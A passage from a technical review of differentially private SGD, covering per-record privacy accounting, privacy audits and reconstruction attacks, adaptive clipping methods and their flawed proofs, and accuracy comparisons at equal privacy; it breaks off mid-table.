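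Adding up the steps is harder. Standard composition assumes the worst possible model at every step, and for a neural network there is usually some setting of the parameters at which a given record's gradient reaches C. Thudi and colleagues prove that an average over the models that training is likely to reach is enough, provided that the average gives extra weight to the bad ones. The last step, for example, contributes

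ln E[exp(p(a − 1)D)] / (p(a − 1)),

where D is the one-step bound for a randomly reached model and p is a number above 1 that the analyst chooses. A very large p brings the result close to the worst case. A small p makes the bound for earlier steps useless, because the order a grows with each step back from the end, and at p = 2 it roughly doubles each time. They settled on three times the number of steps.

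Suppose that just before the last of 10,000 steps, the record's gradient has norm 0.4 in 99% of training runs and norm 4 in the other 1%. With p = 30,000, the last step contributes about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. The runs with norm 4 make this about five times what it would be if the norm were always 0.4, but it is still a twentieth of the worst-case figure.

Thudi and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and batches of 128, repeating each training run to estimate the averages. For some records, ε was less than a tenth of the standard guarantee. In the first few steps, their bound was worse than the standard one because the order a is highest then. On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came in the second half of training, which is when the critics want to cut the noise. The bound was lower on average for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, especially at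 the end of training.

They also conclude that for some records more noise isn't always better for privacy. A plausible reason is that less noise lets the model fit a record sooner, which shortens its gradient. But their evidence is that the leak from these records was a smaller fraction of the worst-case bound at the noise level for ε = 10 than at the level for ε = 1. The worst-case bound is much higher at ε = 10, so a smaller fraction of it can still be a larger leak.

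### Which records have a margin

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, had tried a cheaper approach a year earlier. They measured every record's gradient norm a few times per pass over the data and used it in place of C in the accounting. Rounding the norms to the nearest hundredth of C cut the accounting time on CIFAR-10 from more than seven hours to under three seconds. This produces an ε for each record from a single training run:

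| Dataset | 10th percentile | 30th | Median | 70th | 90th | Reported ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 4.89 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

About 3% of the MNIST records reached the worst case, compared with about 35% on CIFAR-10.

These figures are also indirect evidence about gradient norms in private runs, because a record's ε can be low only if its gradients were short. Under the zCDP formula ε is nearly proportional to the norm, which would put the median MNIST record at a fifth of C or less, averaged over the run. Most of the noise was surplus for such a record. The median CIFAR-10 record was much closer to C, so a lower bound would have saved less noise there and also cost less protection. (C was 1 on CIFAR-10, following De and colleagues, and the median gradient norm at the start of training on MNIST.)

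In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, Yu, Kamath and colleagues varied C without changing the reported ε. About 2% of records reached the worst-case ε when C was 1.5 times the median initial gradient norm, and nearly 70% did when C was a tenth of the median. Lowering C from 1.5 to 0.5 times the median raised the average ε from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships and from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy. In this experiment, lowering C therefore shrank the margin between individual records' ε and the reported ε, most of all for the images that the model classified least accurately.

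Thudi and colleagues object that this accounting treats the intermediate models as fixed, although training produces them at random. The figures apply to the sequence of models that one run produced, and adding or removing a record could have changed that sequence. Averaging over several runs avoids this problem but takes much more computation.

### Why these figures are not a promise

A low per-record ε applies only to a particular record in a particular dataset. A crossed 7 has a short gradient if the training set contains many crossed 7s, but it could be an outlier in a dataset without them. The standard guarantee holds even if an adversary controls all the other records and chooses them to make the gradient long. Thudi and colleagues therefore say that attacks on well-protected records are guaranteed to fail only if the adversary has too little control over the possible training datasets.

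Each record's ε is private information, as are the gradient norms used to compute it. Yu, Kamath and colleagues suggest telling each ε only to the record's owner, or publishing noisy summaries. On MNIST, they estimated the median ε as 0.436, when the true value was 0.431, using an extra privacy budget of ε = 0.1.

If the most exposed records are deleted and the model is retrained, the standard privacy accounting no longer applies, because the choice of records depends on the private data. Deleting some records can also leave others more exposed. Yu, Kamath and colleagues describe a safer way to use the surplus protection, the individual privacy filter, which lets records with short gradients take part in more training steps while holding every record to the same privacy limit.

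### How attacks compare with the reported ε

A privacy accountant gives an upper limit on leakage, while a privacy audit gives a lower limit by training many models with and without a chosen record and measuring how often an attacker can tell them apart. If the two limits meet, the accountant's limit can't be lowered for that setting.

In the worst case, the measured privacy loss reaches the theoretical limit. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) reports that Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2021 with attackers who could see every intermediate model. Their later audits matched the limit on ordinary datasets too. The attackers in such audits insert gradients of the maximum length C, so the result confirms that a record whose gradient reaches the bound gets no more privacy than the theory guarantees. We can infer little from it about a record with a gradient of norm 0.4.

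Weaker audits use a real training image with the wrong label and usually find much less leakage than the reported ε allows. One reason, according to Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, is that the mislabelled image's gradient is not guaranteed to reach C throughout training. In a small convolutional network, its norm starts below C. The surplus noise then protects the test image as it would any other record, so the audit understates the worst-case leakage.

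It is less clear whether a typical record needs this protection. Yu, Kamath and colleagues ran a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training set if its loss is low. The attack did little better than chance against their private models for every group, including those with the highest ε. Without differential privacy, its success rate was 79.7% for cats and 61.4% for ships. Noise clearly helped, but the ordinary guarantee already stopped this attack, so the test couldn't show any benefit from surplus noise, though a test with a stronger attack might.

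Extra noise can't fix some leaks, such as the one Wang and colleagues traced to data-dependent divisors. If a batch has 600 examples without a given record and 601 with it, adding the record multiplies the noise on the average by 600/601, regardless of the record's gradient and whether the noise on the sum is 24 or 2.4.

### When only the final model is public

The standard accounting assumes that an adversary sees every intermediate model. Many developers publish only the last one, and noise from later steps may then hide what happened earlier. Researchers call this privacy amplification by iteration.

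Suppose the loss has the same gradient at all parameter values, and DP-SGD uses a record only in the first of 100 steps. The record shifts the sum of all the updates by at most 4. The noise from 100 steps adds up to a standard deviation of 24 × √100 = 240, so in the final model the record is as well protected as it would be with a noise multiplier of 60. If the trainer cuts the noise to 2.4 for the last 50 steps, the total standard deviation falls to about 171 and the effective multiplier to 43.

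Curvature makes late noise more important. On the bowl-shaped loss described earlier, each update shrinks both the record's shift and the earlier noise by 10%. A record that DP-SGD last used 22 steps before the end would have an effective multiplier of about 140 under constant noise. Cutting the noise tenfold for those 22 steps would reduce this to about 20. On such a loss, noise in the late steps does the most damage to the final model but also provides most of the masking. A multiplier of 20 still gives more privacy than the 6 used to compute the reported ε.

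The theorems behind this effect require a convex and smooth loss, because then the same updates don't push two slightly different models further apart. Feldman and colleagues proved the first version in 2018, for a single pass over the data, and later work extended it to several passes on strongly convex losses.

Even if an attacker sees only the final model, a record that DP-SGD uses throughout the run may gain almost no extra privacy. Annamalai cites a result that, for linear losses, reduces the final model to a single noisy release. In the running example, DP-SGD samples each record about 100 times, so a record whose gradient always has norm 4 and the same direction shifts the total by about 400. The accumulated noise is 24 × √10,000 = 2,400, which is 6 times the shift, so μ ≈ 0.167. Du and colleagues' formula gives almost the same value, 0.168, for someone who sees every model.

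Cebere and colleagues found the same with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, they inserted a gradient of length C along one coordinate at every step of training. They looked only at how far that coordinate had moved by the end, and measured as much leakage as the standard accounting allows. When they inserted the gradient only every 5th or 25th step, the measured leakage fell below that limit, and the gap was larger at 25.

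The gap could mean that noise was hiding the gradient or that the attack was too weak. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss whose gradients make the current model store information about every earlier one. The final model then leaks as much as the whole sequence, so no amplification theorem can cover all losses. Nobody would train on this loss, however, so the result leaves open what happens in ordinary networks.

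Cebere and colleagues studied a simpler worst case, in which every later gradient pushes the model further in the direction the first step seems to have moved it. The batch size affects whether the difference survives, because B gradients can move the sum by BC while the noise has a standard deviation of only σC. In simulations with batches of 1 to 16, there was no privacy amplification when the batch was large relative to the noise. There was some when the batch was small, but the leakage levelled off above zero. The running example has B = 600 and σ = 6, so its batch is very large by this standard.

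Cebere and colleagues note that amplification theorems for non-convex losses require the parameters to stay within a bounded region or to shrink strongly at every step, conditions they consider unrealistic for large networks. So someone who reduces the noise late in a neural network's training may lose some protection for earlier steps, but can't calculate how much.

### Reconstructing images from the first step

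Wei and Liu tested a more direct threat, an insider who reads gradients during training. The attacker starts with a dummy image, computes its gradient, and changes the image until that gradient matches the stolen one. The attack succeeds if the mean squared error between the reconstructed image and the original falls below 0.70 within 300 iterations. They report these success rates on gradients from the first training step:

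| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed C and σ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Quantile-based clipping | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AdaClip | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Wei and Liu's dynamic method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dynamic method seems to protect better than constant noise, even though it lowers the noise during training. At the first step it hasn't lowered the noise yet, so the result depends on the starting σ. Wei and Liu start both methods at C = 4 and σ = 6. With those values, the dynamic method could add no more noise than the fixed one, because it scales the noise to C or to the longest gradient in the batch, whichever is smaller.

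However, Wei and Liu's plot of the noise during MNIST training starts the dynamic method at σ = 15. With C = 4, the noise would be up to 60, compared with 24 for the fixed method. Wei and Liu attribute the result to larger noise early in training, so a higher starting σ is the most likely explanation. If so, fixed settings with σ = 15 should resist the attack equally well at the first step. The dynamic method's accuracy results on MNIST use a starting σ of 6, so the accuracy and the resistance to attack may come from different settings.

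The settings are also unclear for the quantile-based and AdaClip results, which otherwise look like better evidence that surplus noise protects people. Both methods adapt clipping or noise to the gradients during training, and Wei and Liu say they were easier to attack because they add less noise. The quantile-based method supposedly also started at C = 4 and σ = 6, which should have made its first step identical to the fixed method's. But attacks on it succeeded almost three times as often on MNIST.

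The success threshold is also lenient. Successful MNIST reconstructions had an average error of 0.547 under fixed settings and 0.000015 without privacy. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a plain grey image would have an error of at most 0.25 and count as a success. On standardized pixels, where guessing the average brightness everywhere gives an error of about 1, a reconstruction with an error of 0.547 would be a poor but recognizable likeness at best.

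Wei and Liu attacked only the first step, so their test didn't measure what noise protects late in training. Measuring that would require attacking gradients from the last thousand steps twice, once with the noise at 24 and once with it at 3, keeping σ at 6 both times.

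## Whether the bound can follow the gradients without breaking the guarantee

A preset schedule keeps the privacy guarantee because it doesn't depend on the private data, but the trainer has to guess how far the gradients will shrink and when. Wei and Liu's dynamic method instead measures the gradients at every step. It takes the largest per-example gradient norm in the batch after clipping, S, and adds noise with standard deviation σS instead of σC. If any gradient reaches C, then S = C and the noise is unchanged; otherwise, the noise shrinks in proportion to the longest gradient.

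In the running example, a batch whose longest gradient has norm 0.1 would get noise of 0.6 per coordinate instead of 24. The reported ε would stay at 0.823.

Wei and Liu think the bound can safely follow the gradients because a gradient's norm doesn't reveal the value of any of its coordinates. They also argue that composition only requires each step to be differentially private, so each step can use its own sensitivity.

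### How one record changes the noise

Suppose every record's gradient norm is always at most 0.1, and someone adds a record whose gradient norm is 4. Whenever DP-SGD samples that record, S jumps from at most 0.1 to 4, and the noise on every coordinate from at most 0.6 to 24.

With 10,000 parameters, noise of 0.6 per coordinate has a length of about 60. The clipped gradients add at most another 60 for a batch of 600, so the noisy sum has a length of at most about 120. With the new record in the batch, the length is more than 2,300. Anyone who sees the noisy sum can tell whether the batch contains the record, even without knowing the direction of its gradient. DP-SGD samples each record about 100 times in this run, so the record is almost certain to be exposed.

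The Gaussian mechanism's guarantee applies to two bell curves of equal width whose centres differ by at most 1/σ standard deviations. Here the widths differ by a factor of at least 40. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε would have to be about 8 million for a single step to satisfy the definition of differential privacy on this pair of datasets.

Publishing only the final model would not necessarily hide the record. If the loss has the same gradient everywhere, the total noise after 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 60 per coordinate without the record and about 247 with it. With 10,000 coordinates, that difference is easy to detect.

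The noise level can also expose a much smaller outlier. If the longest gradient in a batch has norm 0.1, adding a record whose gradient has norm 0.11 raises the noise by 10%. Someone who knows the rest of the batch can subtract its gradients and estimate the width of the noise with a standard error of about 0.7%, so the change is about 14 standard errors. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of leak in implementations that divide by the actual batch size, but there one record changes the noise by a fraction of a percent.

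These examples counter both of Wei and Liu's arguments. Differential privacy has to hide whether a record was present, and the width of the noise can reveal that without revealing any coordinate. Composition allows a different sensitivity at each step, but only if each step is private.

The leak can only occur in batches where the method reduces the noise, because if some other gradient reaches C, then S = C with or without the new record. Large batches often contain such a gradient. If just 1% of gradients reach C, only about one in 400 batches of 600 records has none, so the method would hardly ever reduce the noise.

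### Local and global sensitivity

The Gaussian mechanism uses global sensitivity, which is the largest change over all pairs of neighbouring datasets. Wei and Liu's formal definition is global too. Local sensitivity is the largest change between the actual dataset and any of its neighbours. It can be much smaller than global sensitivity, but it depends on the data.

Suppose the median of an even number of values is the lower of the middle two. The median of 0, 0 and 100 is 0, and adding or removing any one value between 0 and 100 doesn't change it, so the local sensitivity is zero. With a second 100 in the dataset, the median is still 0, but adding a third would move it to 100, so the local sensitivity is 100. An algorithm that scaled its noise to local sensitivity would release exactly 0 for the first dataset and a very noisy number for the second, although they differ by one record.

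The batch maximum is the largest change that removing a record could cause, but local sensitivity also covers adding a record. If any possible record has a gradient of norm C or more, the local sensitivity of the clipped sum is C for every batch, the same as the global sensitivity. Calculating the local sensitivity accurately would therefore not reduce the noise.

### The published proof

Wei and colleagues use the batch maximum in federated learning and give a proof that it is private. They consider noise z with a density proportional to

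e^(−β‖z‖), where β = Bε/(2S).

Let w₁ and w₂ be the parameters that minimize the loss on two batches that differ in one example. For both batches to produce the same output, their noise vectors must differ by w₁ − w₂, so the ratio of the noise densities is at most e^(β‖w₁ − w₂‖). If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, changing one example can't move the minimum far. When that amount is 1, the distance is at most 2S/B, so the ratio is at most e^ε.

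The theorem is stated only for certain forms of convexity, which rule out ordinary neural networks. The more serious problem is that the proof uses the same β, and therefore the same S, for both batches. That is correct if S is a fixed bound such as C. If S is the batch maximum, the two densities have different widths, and the proof leaves out this difference, which is what exposes the record. When S rises from 0.1 to 4, the density at z = 0 falls by a factor of 40 for each coordinate, so over 10,000 coordinates the ratio has about 16,000 digits.

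The proof also describes a different algorithm. It adds noise to the parameters that minimize the loss on a batch, whereas the training algorithm Wei and colleagues use adds noise to gradients. They call the noise Gaussian, but the density in the proof lacks the squared norm that a Gaussian has in its exponent. Even for a convex model, the theorem wouldn't justify the reported ε, so accuracy results for batch-maximum sensitivity can't be treated as results at that ε.

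### Paying to measure the norms

A clipping bound can depend on the data if, given everything released so far, it is the same for both neighbouring datasets. The largest gradient norm in the batch doesn't meet this condition because it can't be calculated from earlier outputs. A bound calculated from a noisy measurement of the gradient norms meets it if the algorithm treats the measurement as a released output and includes its privacy loss in the total.

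Wei and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the federated proof, calculate this cost for their method, DC-SGD. Suppose each step releases a count with noise σ_H, and one record changes the count by at most 1. The same step releases the clipped gradients with noise multiplier σ_T. Dividing each release by its noise gives one long vector with noise of 1 on every coordinate, to which a single record contributes at most

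√(1/σ_T² + 1/σ_H²).

Setting this equal to 1/σ makes the step exactly as private as ordinary DP-SGD with multiplier σ. The gradients therefore need

σ_T = (1/σ² − 1/σ_H²)^(−1/2).

In the running example, adding noise of 30 to the count would raise the gradient multiplier from 6 to 6.12, and noise of 12 would raise it to 6.93. With noise of 6 or less, the count would use the whole budget, leaving none for the gradients.

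The cheapest useful measurement is a single count. Andrew and colleagues' 2021 method, designed for client updates in federated learning, tracks a chosen quantile of the norms. Applied to per-example gradients, each step goes like this:

1. Count the gradients in the batch that are no longer than the current C.
2. Add noise to the count and divide by the expected batch size to get a share, s.
3. Multiply C by exp(−η_C(s − p)), where p is the target share and η_C sets the speed.

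If p = 0.5, η_C = 0.2 and every gradient is shorter than C, each step lowers C by about 10%, so C would fall from 4 to 0.5 in about 21 steps. In tests of this method, Wei and colleagues added noise of B/20 to the count, which is 30 in the running example and uses little of the privacy budget. The trainer still has to choose p and η_C. Wei and colleagues searched 45 combinations, compared with 10 values for a fixed C.

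### The bias that quantile clipping keeps

Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, proves that clipping bias can remain when the bound follows any fixed quantile below 100%, and gives examples where training converges to the wrong point even when the bound follows the median.

In the earlier one-parameter model, the gradient is x + 10 for 60% of the examples and x for the other 40%, and the average loss is lowest at x = −6. Suppose C is always the exact median norm. At x = −6, the larger group's gradients are 4 and the smaller group's are −6. The median norm is 4, so clipping shortens the −6 to −4, and the average gradient becomes 0.8 instead of zero, which pushes x down. As x falls, the larger group's gradients shrink, the median shrinks with them, and clipping shortens the smaller group's gradients to the same size. Training stops only at x = −10,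 the best value for the larger group alone. With C fixed at 4, it would have stopped at −7.33, which is closer to −6.

The noise doesn't help the model either, because it is proportional to the bound, which has fallen to zero. On a plot of gradient norms, this run would look like a success for adaptive clipping.

Shulgin bounds the size of the problem. Let v again be the typical distance between a per-example gradient and the true average gradient. The average clipped gradient then equals a shortened copy of the true gradient plus an error of at most

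v√(1 − p).

The bound C is at most ‖∇L‖ + v/√(1 − p). With v = 2, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the maximum error from 1.41 to 0.2. But when the true gradient is near zero, the same change raises the largest possible C from 2.8 to 20, and the noise rises with C.

Without privacy noise, letting p approach 1 during training can remove the error. If both 1 − p and the learning rate shrink like 1/√t, the average squared gradient shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T. An earlier analysis by Shulgin and Richtárik guaranteed only T^(−1/3). With privacy noise, the convergence bound contains another term proportional to 1/(1 − p), so the same schedule amplifies the noise. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm uses the exact quantile, but a private algorithm has only a noisy estimate.

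### Private histograms and DC-SGD

DC-SGD measures more of the distribution of gradient norms. At each step it clips with the current C and updates the model. It then sorts the norms of the unclipped gradients into 20 bins, puts any norm beyond the range into the last bin, and adds noise to every bin. Each record falls into only one bin, so the sensitivity is 1, the same as for a single count. DC-SGD uses the noisy histogram to choose the next step's C and, where necessary, a new range for the bins.

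One version, DC-SGD-P, sets C at a chosen percentile, so it should have the same lasting bias as other quantile methods. The other, DC-SGD-E, chooses the C that minimizes an estimate of the squared error:

dσ_T²C²/B² + average of max(‖gᵢ‖ − C, 0)².

The first term comes from the noise, and the second from the length that clipping removes. The algorithm tries 20 values from 0.1 to 2 times the current C, and searches further if the best value is at either end of that range.

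In the running example with 10,000 parameters, the first term is about C². If every gradient has norm 0.5, the total is C² + (0.5 − C)², which is lowest at C = 0.25, so DC-SGD-E would clip every gradient to half its length. It clips much harder for larger models. Wei and colleagues trained one network with about 12 million parameters, using batches of 256. With a noise multiplier of 1, the factor in front of C² is about 180, so the formula would put C below a hundredth of the average gradient norm. Nearly every gradient would then be longer than C, which is what defenders of a small fixed bound recommend.

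The formula also counts an error when clipping shortens all gradients by the same factor, even though a higher learning rate can offset this. The estimate can't distinguish such shortening from clipping that pulls the average towards one group, because a histogram of norms contains no information about direction.

The main result of Wei and colleagues is a gain of 10.62 percentage points over DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. That comparison charges DP-SGD for tuning: it has to divide its privacy budget among ten training runs with different values of C, while DC-SGD-E trains once. They also compared the methods without charging for tuning. These are their test accuracies in percent at ε = 2, all with Adam:

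| Task and model | Fixed C, tuning charged | DC-SGD-E, tuning charged | Fixed C, tuning free | Du and colleagues' decay of C, tuning free | DC-SGD-E, tuning free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 94.2 | 94.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 33.3 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 44.5 | 44.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet-34 | 69.8 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| QNLI (text), BERT-base | 72.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

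If tuning isn't counted against the privacy budget, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 0.35 points, less than the variation between runs, and DC-SGD-E does worse than a fixed bound on MNIST. So most of the 10.62-point gain came from avoiding the search for C. Automatic clipping also avoids that search, and it doesn't need a histogram, but the comparison didn't include it or a small C chosen without tuning.

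The default histogram noise, σ_H = 5, suits runs where σ is about 1, since it raises the gradient multiplier by only 2% there. This default can't be used in the running example, where σ is 6. Wei and colleagues set σ_H to 12 when σ is above 3, which would increase the gradient noise in the example by 15%.

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, use a similar histogram in a system that lets several data owners train a model inside secure hardware. They treat two datasets as neighbours if one record has been changed. That record can leave one bin and enter another, so the sensitivity is √2, and the same noise uses twice as much of the budget under zCDP. Their system applies the new percentile to the current batch, so C doesn't lag a step behind, but it can't clip any gradient until it has the norms for the whole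 batch. DC-SGD waits a step partly because large batches are often processed in small pieces, and holding all the unclipped gradients would take too much memory.

### A controller that reads only the weights

Measuring quantities that are already differentially private uses no extra privacy budget. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* proposes WW-DP-SGD, which sets C from the model's weights. Each noisy step produces new weights, and anyone who has seen them can work out the next C.

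Every 10, 50 or 100 steps, the method takes the weight matrix of one layer and calculates its squared singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. It fits a power law to the largest of them, with density proportional to λ^(−ζ), and smooths the exponent ζ over time. Then it updates the bound:

C_new = C · exp(κ · sat((ζ − 4)/2)),

where sat limits its argument to the range from −1 to 1 and κ sets the speed. An exponent above 4 raises C, and one below 4 lowers it.

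The target comes from earlier observations that well-trained networks tend to have exponents between about 2 and 6. No theorem links ζ to the lengths of the gradients or to the best C. If ζ stays at 6 or above, C grows by a factor of e^κ at every check, regardless of the gradients. With κ = 0.1, ten checks would multiply C by 2.7. Optional upper and lower limits keep C from growing or shrinking too far, but the trainer has to choose them.

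WW-DP-SGD's accuracy gains over other adaptive methods are small. On CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 8, with moderately uneven classes, WW-DP-SGD reached 59.57% and automatic clipping 59.23%, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.32 over five runs. With more uneven classes, another adaptive method beat WW-DP-SGD, 57.87% to 57.28%.

The update rule as printed also has the leak that Wang and colleagues found, because it divides the noisy sum by the number of examples actually drawn. Dividing by the expected batch size would fix this without changing the controller.

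A controller of this kind uses no extra privacy budget because it receives no new information about individual gradients. The released weights reflect noisy averages, and we can't tell from those whether the per-example gradients are short or are long and cancel out. Measuring their lengths would use some of the privacy budget.

### Sensitivity from limits on the weights

Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, do without gradient clipping. They limit the norm of each layer's weights and use the limits to calculate how long any gradient could be. Their algorithm, Lip-DP-SGD, relies on Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how much a function can stretch a change in its input. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights of layer k is at most

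τ · c_(k+1) · c_(k+2) ⋯ c_K · X_k

long, where τ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, each c is that of a later layer, and X_k is the largest possible input to layer k, with an extra factor for image layers. The constants c depend on the current weights, which are already private, so the noise can change during training at no privacy cost. If the bound is valid for every possible record, clipping is unnecessary and there is no clipping bias.

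Barczewski and Ramon define X_k in their derivation as the largest input norm in the current batch. Scaling the noise or the gradients directly by X_k would bring back the batch-maximum problem, because one unusual image could change X_k. Fixing a limit on the inputs in advance would avoid this.

The bound can also be very loose. With τ = √2, inputs of length 1 and two later layers that can each double a change, the first layer's gradient has a length of at most about 5.7. With nine such layers the bound rises to about 724, although few real inputs would produce the full doubling at every layer. Tighter limits on the weights reduce the noise but rule out some models, possibly including the most accurate ones.

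More fundamentally, a bound that covers every possible record can't shrink to zero with the gradients of the actual records. Suppose every example in the one-parameter model is publicly known to have its lowest loss between x = −10 and x = 0. At x = −6, no gradient can be longer than 6, so the trainer can leave the gradients unclipped and find the correct minimum. But the bound is at least 5 everywhere, however well the model fits the data. A classifier's bound must also cover mislabelled images, because someone could always add one. The misclassified image in the earlier example had a gradient norm of at least 4.3, so a valid bound for that model must be higher than the running example's original C of 4.

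## How much accuracy and speed are gained at equal privacy

A preset schedule that lowers only the clipping bound C leaves σ, q and T unchanged, so any given accountant computes the same ε as for a constant bound. The two can therefore be compared for accuracy at equal privacy. In comparisons by Wei and Liu, Du and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, the schedule's effect ranged from a slight loss of accuracy to a gain of more than 37 percentage points, partly because some of the constant bounds were much better choices than others.

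### Lowering a good bound and lowering a bad one

Wei and Liu trained small networks on six datasets with σ = 6 and constant bounds of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They repeated each run with C falling in a straight line to half its starting value. These are the accuracies in percent, first for whichever starting bound did best and then for C = 32:

| Dataset | Best constant C | Best decaying C | Constant C = 32 | C decaying from 32 |
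|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.3 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 50.7 |
| LFW (faces) | 70.9 | 71.4 | 40.6 | 60.6 |
| Purchase-10 (shopping records) | 74.4 | 74.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| Purchase-50 (shopping records) | 57.4 | 58.1 | 50.3 | 56.2 |

Decaying the clipping bound added 0.2 to 0.7 points of accuracy with the best starting bound and 3.8 to 20 points when starting from C = 32. But a constant bound of 4 gave higher accuracy than decay from 32 on all six datasets. So decay seems mainly to compensate for a starting bound that is too high, and choosing a lower one works better. At C = 1, decay reduced accuracy on five of the six datasets.

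The small gain at the best bound may still be real. Decay came out ahead on all six datasets, which would happen only about once in 64 tries if it made no difference. But the gain is modest compared with the accuracy lost to private training. Non-private training reached 98.9% on MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR-10, so decay closed about a ninth of the gap between private and non-private accuracy on MNIST and about a fortieth on CIFAR-10.

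Wei and Liu don't report their learning rate. If they used the same one for every clipping bound C, raising C from 4 to 32 also made the added noise in each update eight times as large. In that case, a lower learning rate might have improved the runs at C = 32 as much as the schedule did.

Lowering σ during training on MNIST also raised accuracy, from 95.96% with constant settings to between 95.99% and 96.14%, depending on the shape of the decay. Each run started at σ = 6 and stopped when it had used up ε = 0.823. The test was mild, since the run with linear decay lasted 9,450 steps instead of 10,000, which implies that σ averaged only about 3% below 6. Lowering C and σ together gave 96.45% to 96.65%, compared with 96.39% for lowering C alone.

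Wei and Liu's headline results are higher than these, but they come from scaling the noise to the longest gradient in the batch. With C = 4, this raised MNIST accuracy from 96.0% to 97.7%, and also lowering C raised it to 97.8%. Lowering C alone gave 96.4%, so more than three-quarters of the 1.8-point improvement depends on noise whose scale can expose a single record. No one has established an ε for the runs that used this noise, so they can't count as gains at equal privacy.

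### Fewer steps to the same accuracy

A schedule that reaches a given accuracy sooner could also save time and some privacy budget. Wei and Liu counted the steps the decaying bound needed to match the final accuracy of the constant-noise run at C = 4. On MNIST, it reached that accuracy, 96.0%, after 7,996 steps instead of 10,000. Stopping there would reduce ε from 0.823 to 0.735. The decaying bound saved 12% of the steps on CIFAR-10 and about 4% on the two sets of shopping records.

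This comparison favours the schedule in two ways. First, the constant-noise run counts as taking all 10,000 steps by definition, although it may have reached 96.0% accuracy earlier and then stayed near it. Second, C = 4 wasn't the best constant bound on MNIST. At C = 2 the constant-noise run ended at 96.3%, so it probably passed the target before the last step.

The standard accounting also assumes that the private data doesn't influence the number of steps, so it doesn't justify the lower ε for a trainer who stops as soon as the accuracy is good enough. To guarantee ε = 0.735, the trainer would have to commit to 7,996 steps before training, without any way to know in advance that the target accuracy would take that many.

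On MNIST, the schedule cuts the number of steps by 20% but total training time by only about 17%, because each step takes slightly longer. Wei and Liu measured 1.70 seconds per step with the schedule and 1.63 without it. Non-private training took only 0.14 seconds per step.

### Larger gains at small ε

Du and colleagues tested steeper schedules, in which C and σ could each fall by up to a factor of ten, on privacy budgets from ε = 0.1 to ε = 9. These are some of their accuracies in percent:

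| Task | ε | Constant C and σ | Lower σ only | Lower C only | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 91.18 | 91.67 | 93.95 | 94.35 |
| MNIST | 1.2 | 95.50 | 96.06 | 96.17 | 96.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.4 | 76.77 | 77.81 | 78.11 | 78.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.2 | 80.45 | 80.95 | 82.83 | 83.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 82.55 | 83.10 | 83.64 | 83.81 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.5 | 63.62 | 64.92 | 65.44 | 65.63 |
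| IMDB (film reviews) | 9 | 78.60 | 78.56 | 79.42 | 79.61 |
| Names by country | 1 | 62.71 | 64.10 | 66.66 | 67.30 |
| Names by country | 8 | 74.15 | 75.50 | 74.78 | 75.75 |

On MNIST, lowering the clipping bound and the noise during training adds 3.17 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 0.4 and 0.84 points at ε = 1.2. Accuracy at ε = 0.4 is 94.35%, higher than the 93.80% that constant settings reached with a looser privacy budget of ε = 0.6. On the names task, the gain falls from 4.59 points at ε = 1 to 1.60 at ε = 8.

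The noise-floor calculation predicts this pattern. A larger ε allows a smaller σ, and the loss that noise adds at each step is proportional to σ², so a schedule has less added loss to remove. But the gain doesn't fall steadily as ε grows. On Fashion-MNIST it was 1.73 points at ε = 0.4, 2.77 at ε = 1.2 and 1.26 at ε = 2. On IMDB it fell from 2.01 points at ε = 0.5 to 1.06 at ε = 1, then stayed near one point up to ε = 9. Lowering σ alone on IMDB at ε = 9 gave accuracy 0.04 points below that of constant settings.

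The IMDB runs also matter because they used Adam. If every gradient were longer than C, Adam would largely cancel the effect of lowering C, so the gains from lowering it suggest that a fair share of gradients were shorter. But Adam takes about a thousand steps to adjust to a new gradient size, and Du and colleagues don't state the batch size for IMDB. If the 25 passes over the data took only one or two thousand steps, lowering C could still have acted partly like lowering the learning rate.

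### The much larger gains in Dyn-D2P

Zhu and colleagues report by far the largest gains. They simulated a network of 20 computers with no central server on a single machine, divided each dataset among the 20, and gave each simulated computer its own guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁴. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Task | Settings | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Constant C and σ | 46.37 | 52.38 | 60.02 | 71.11 |
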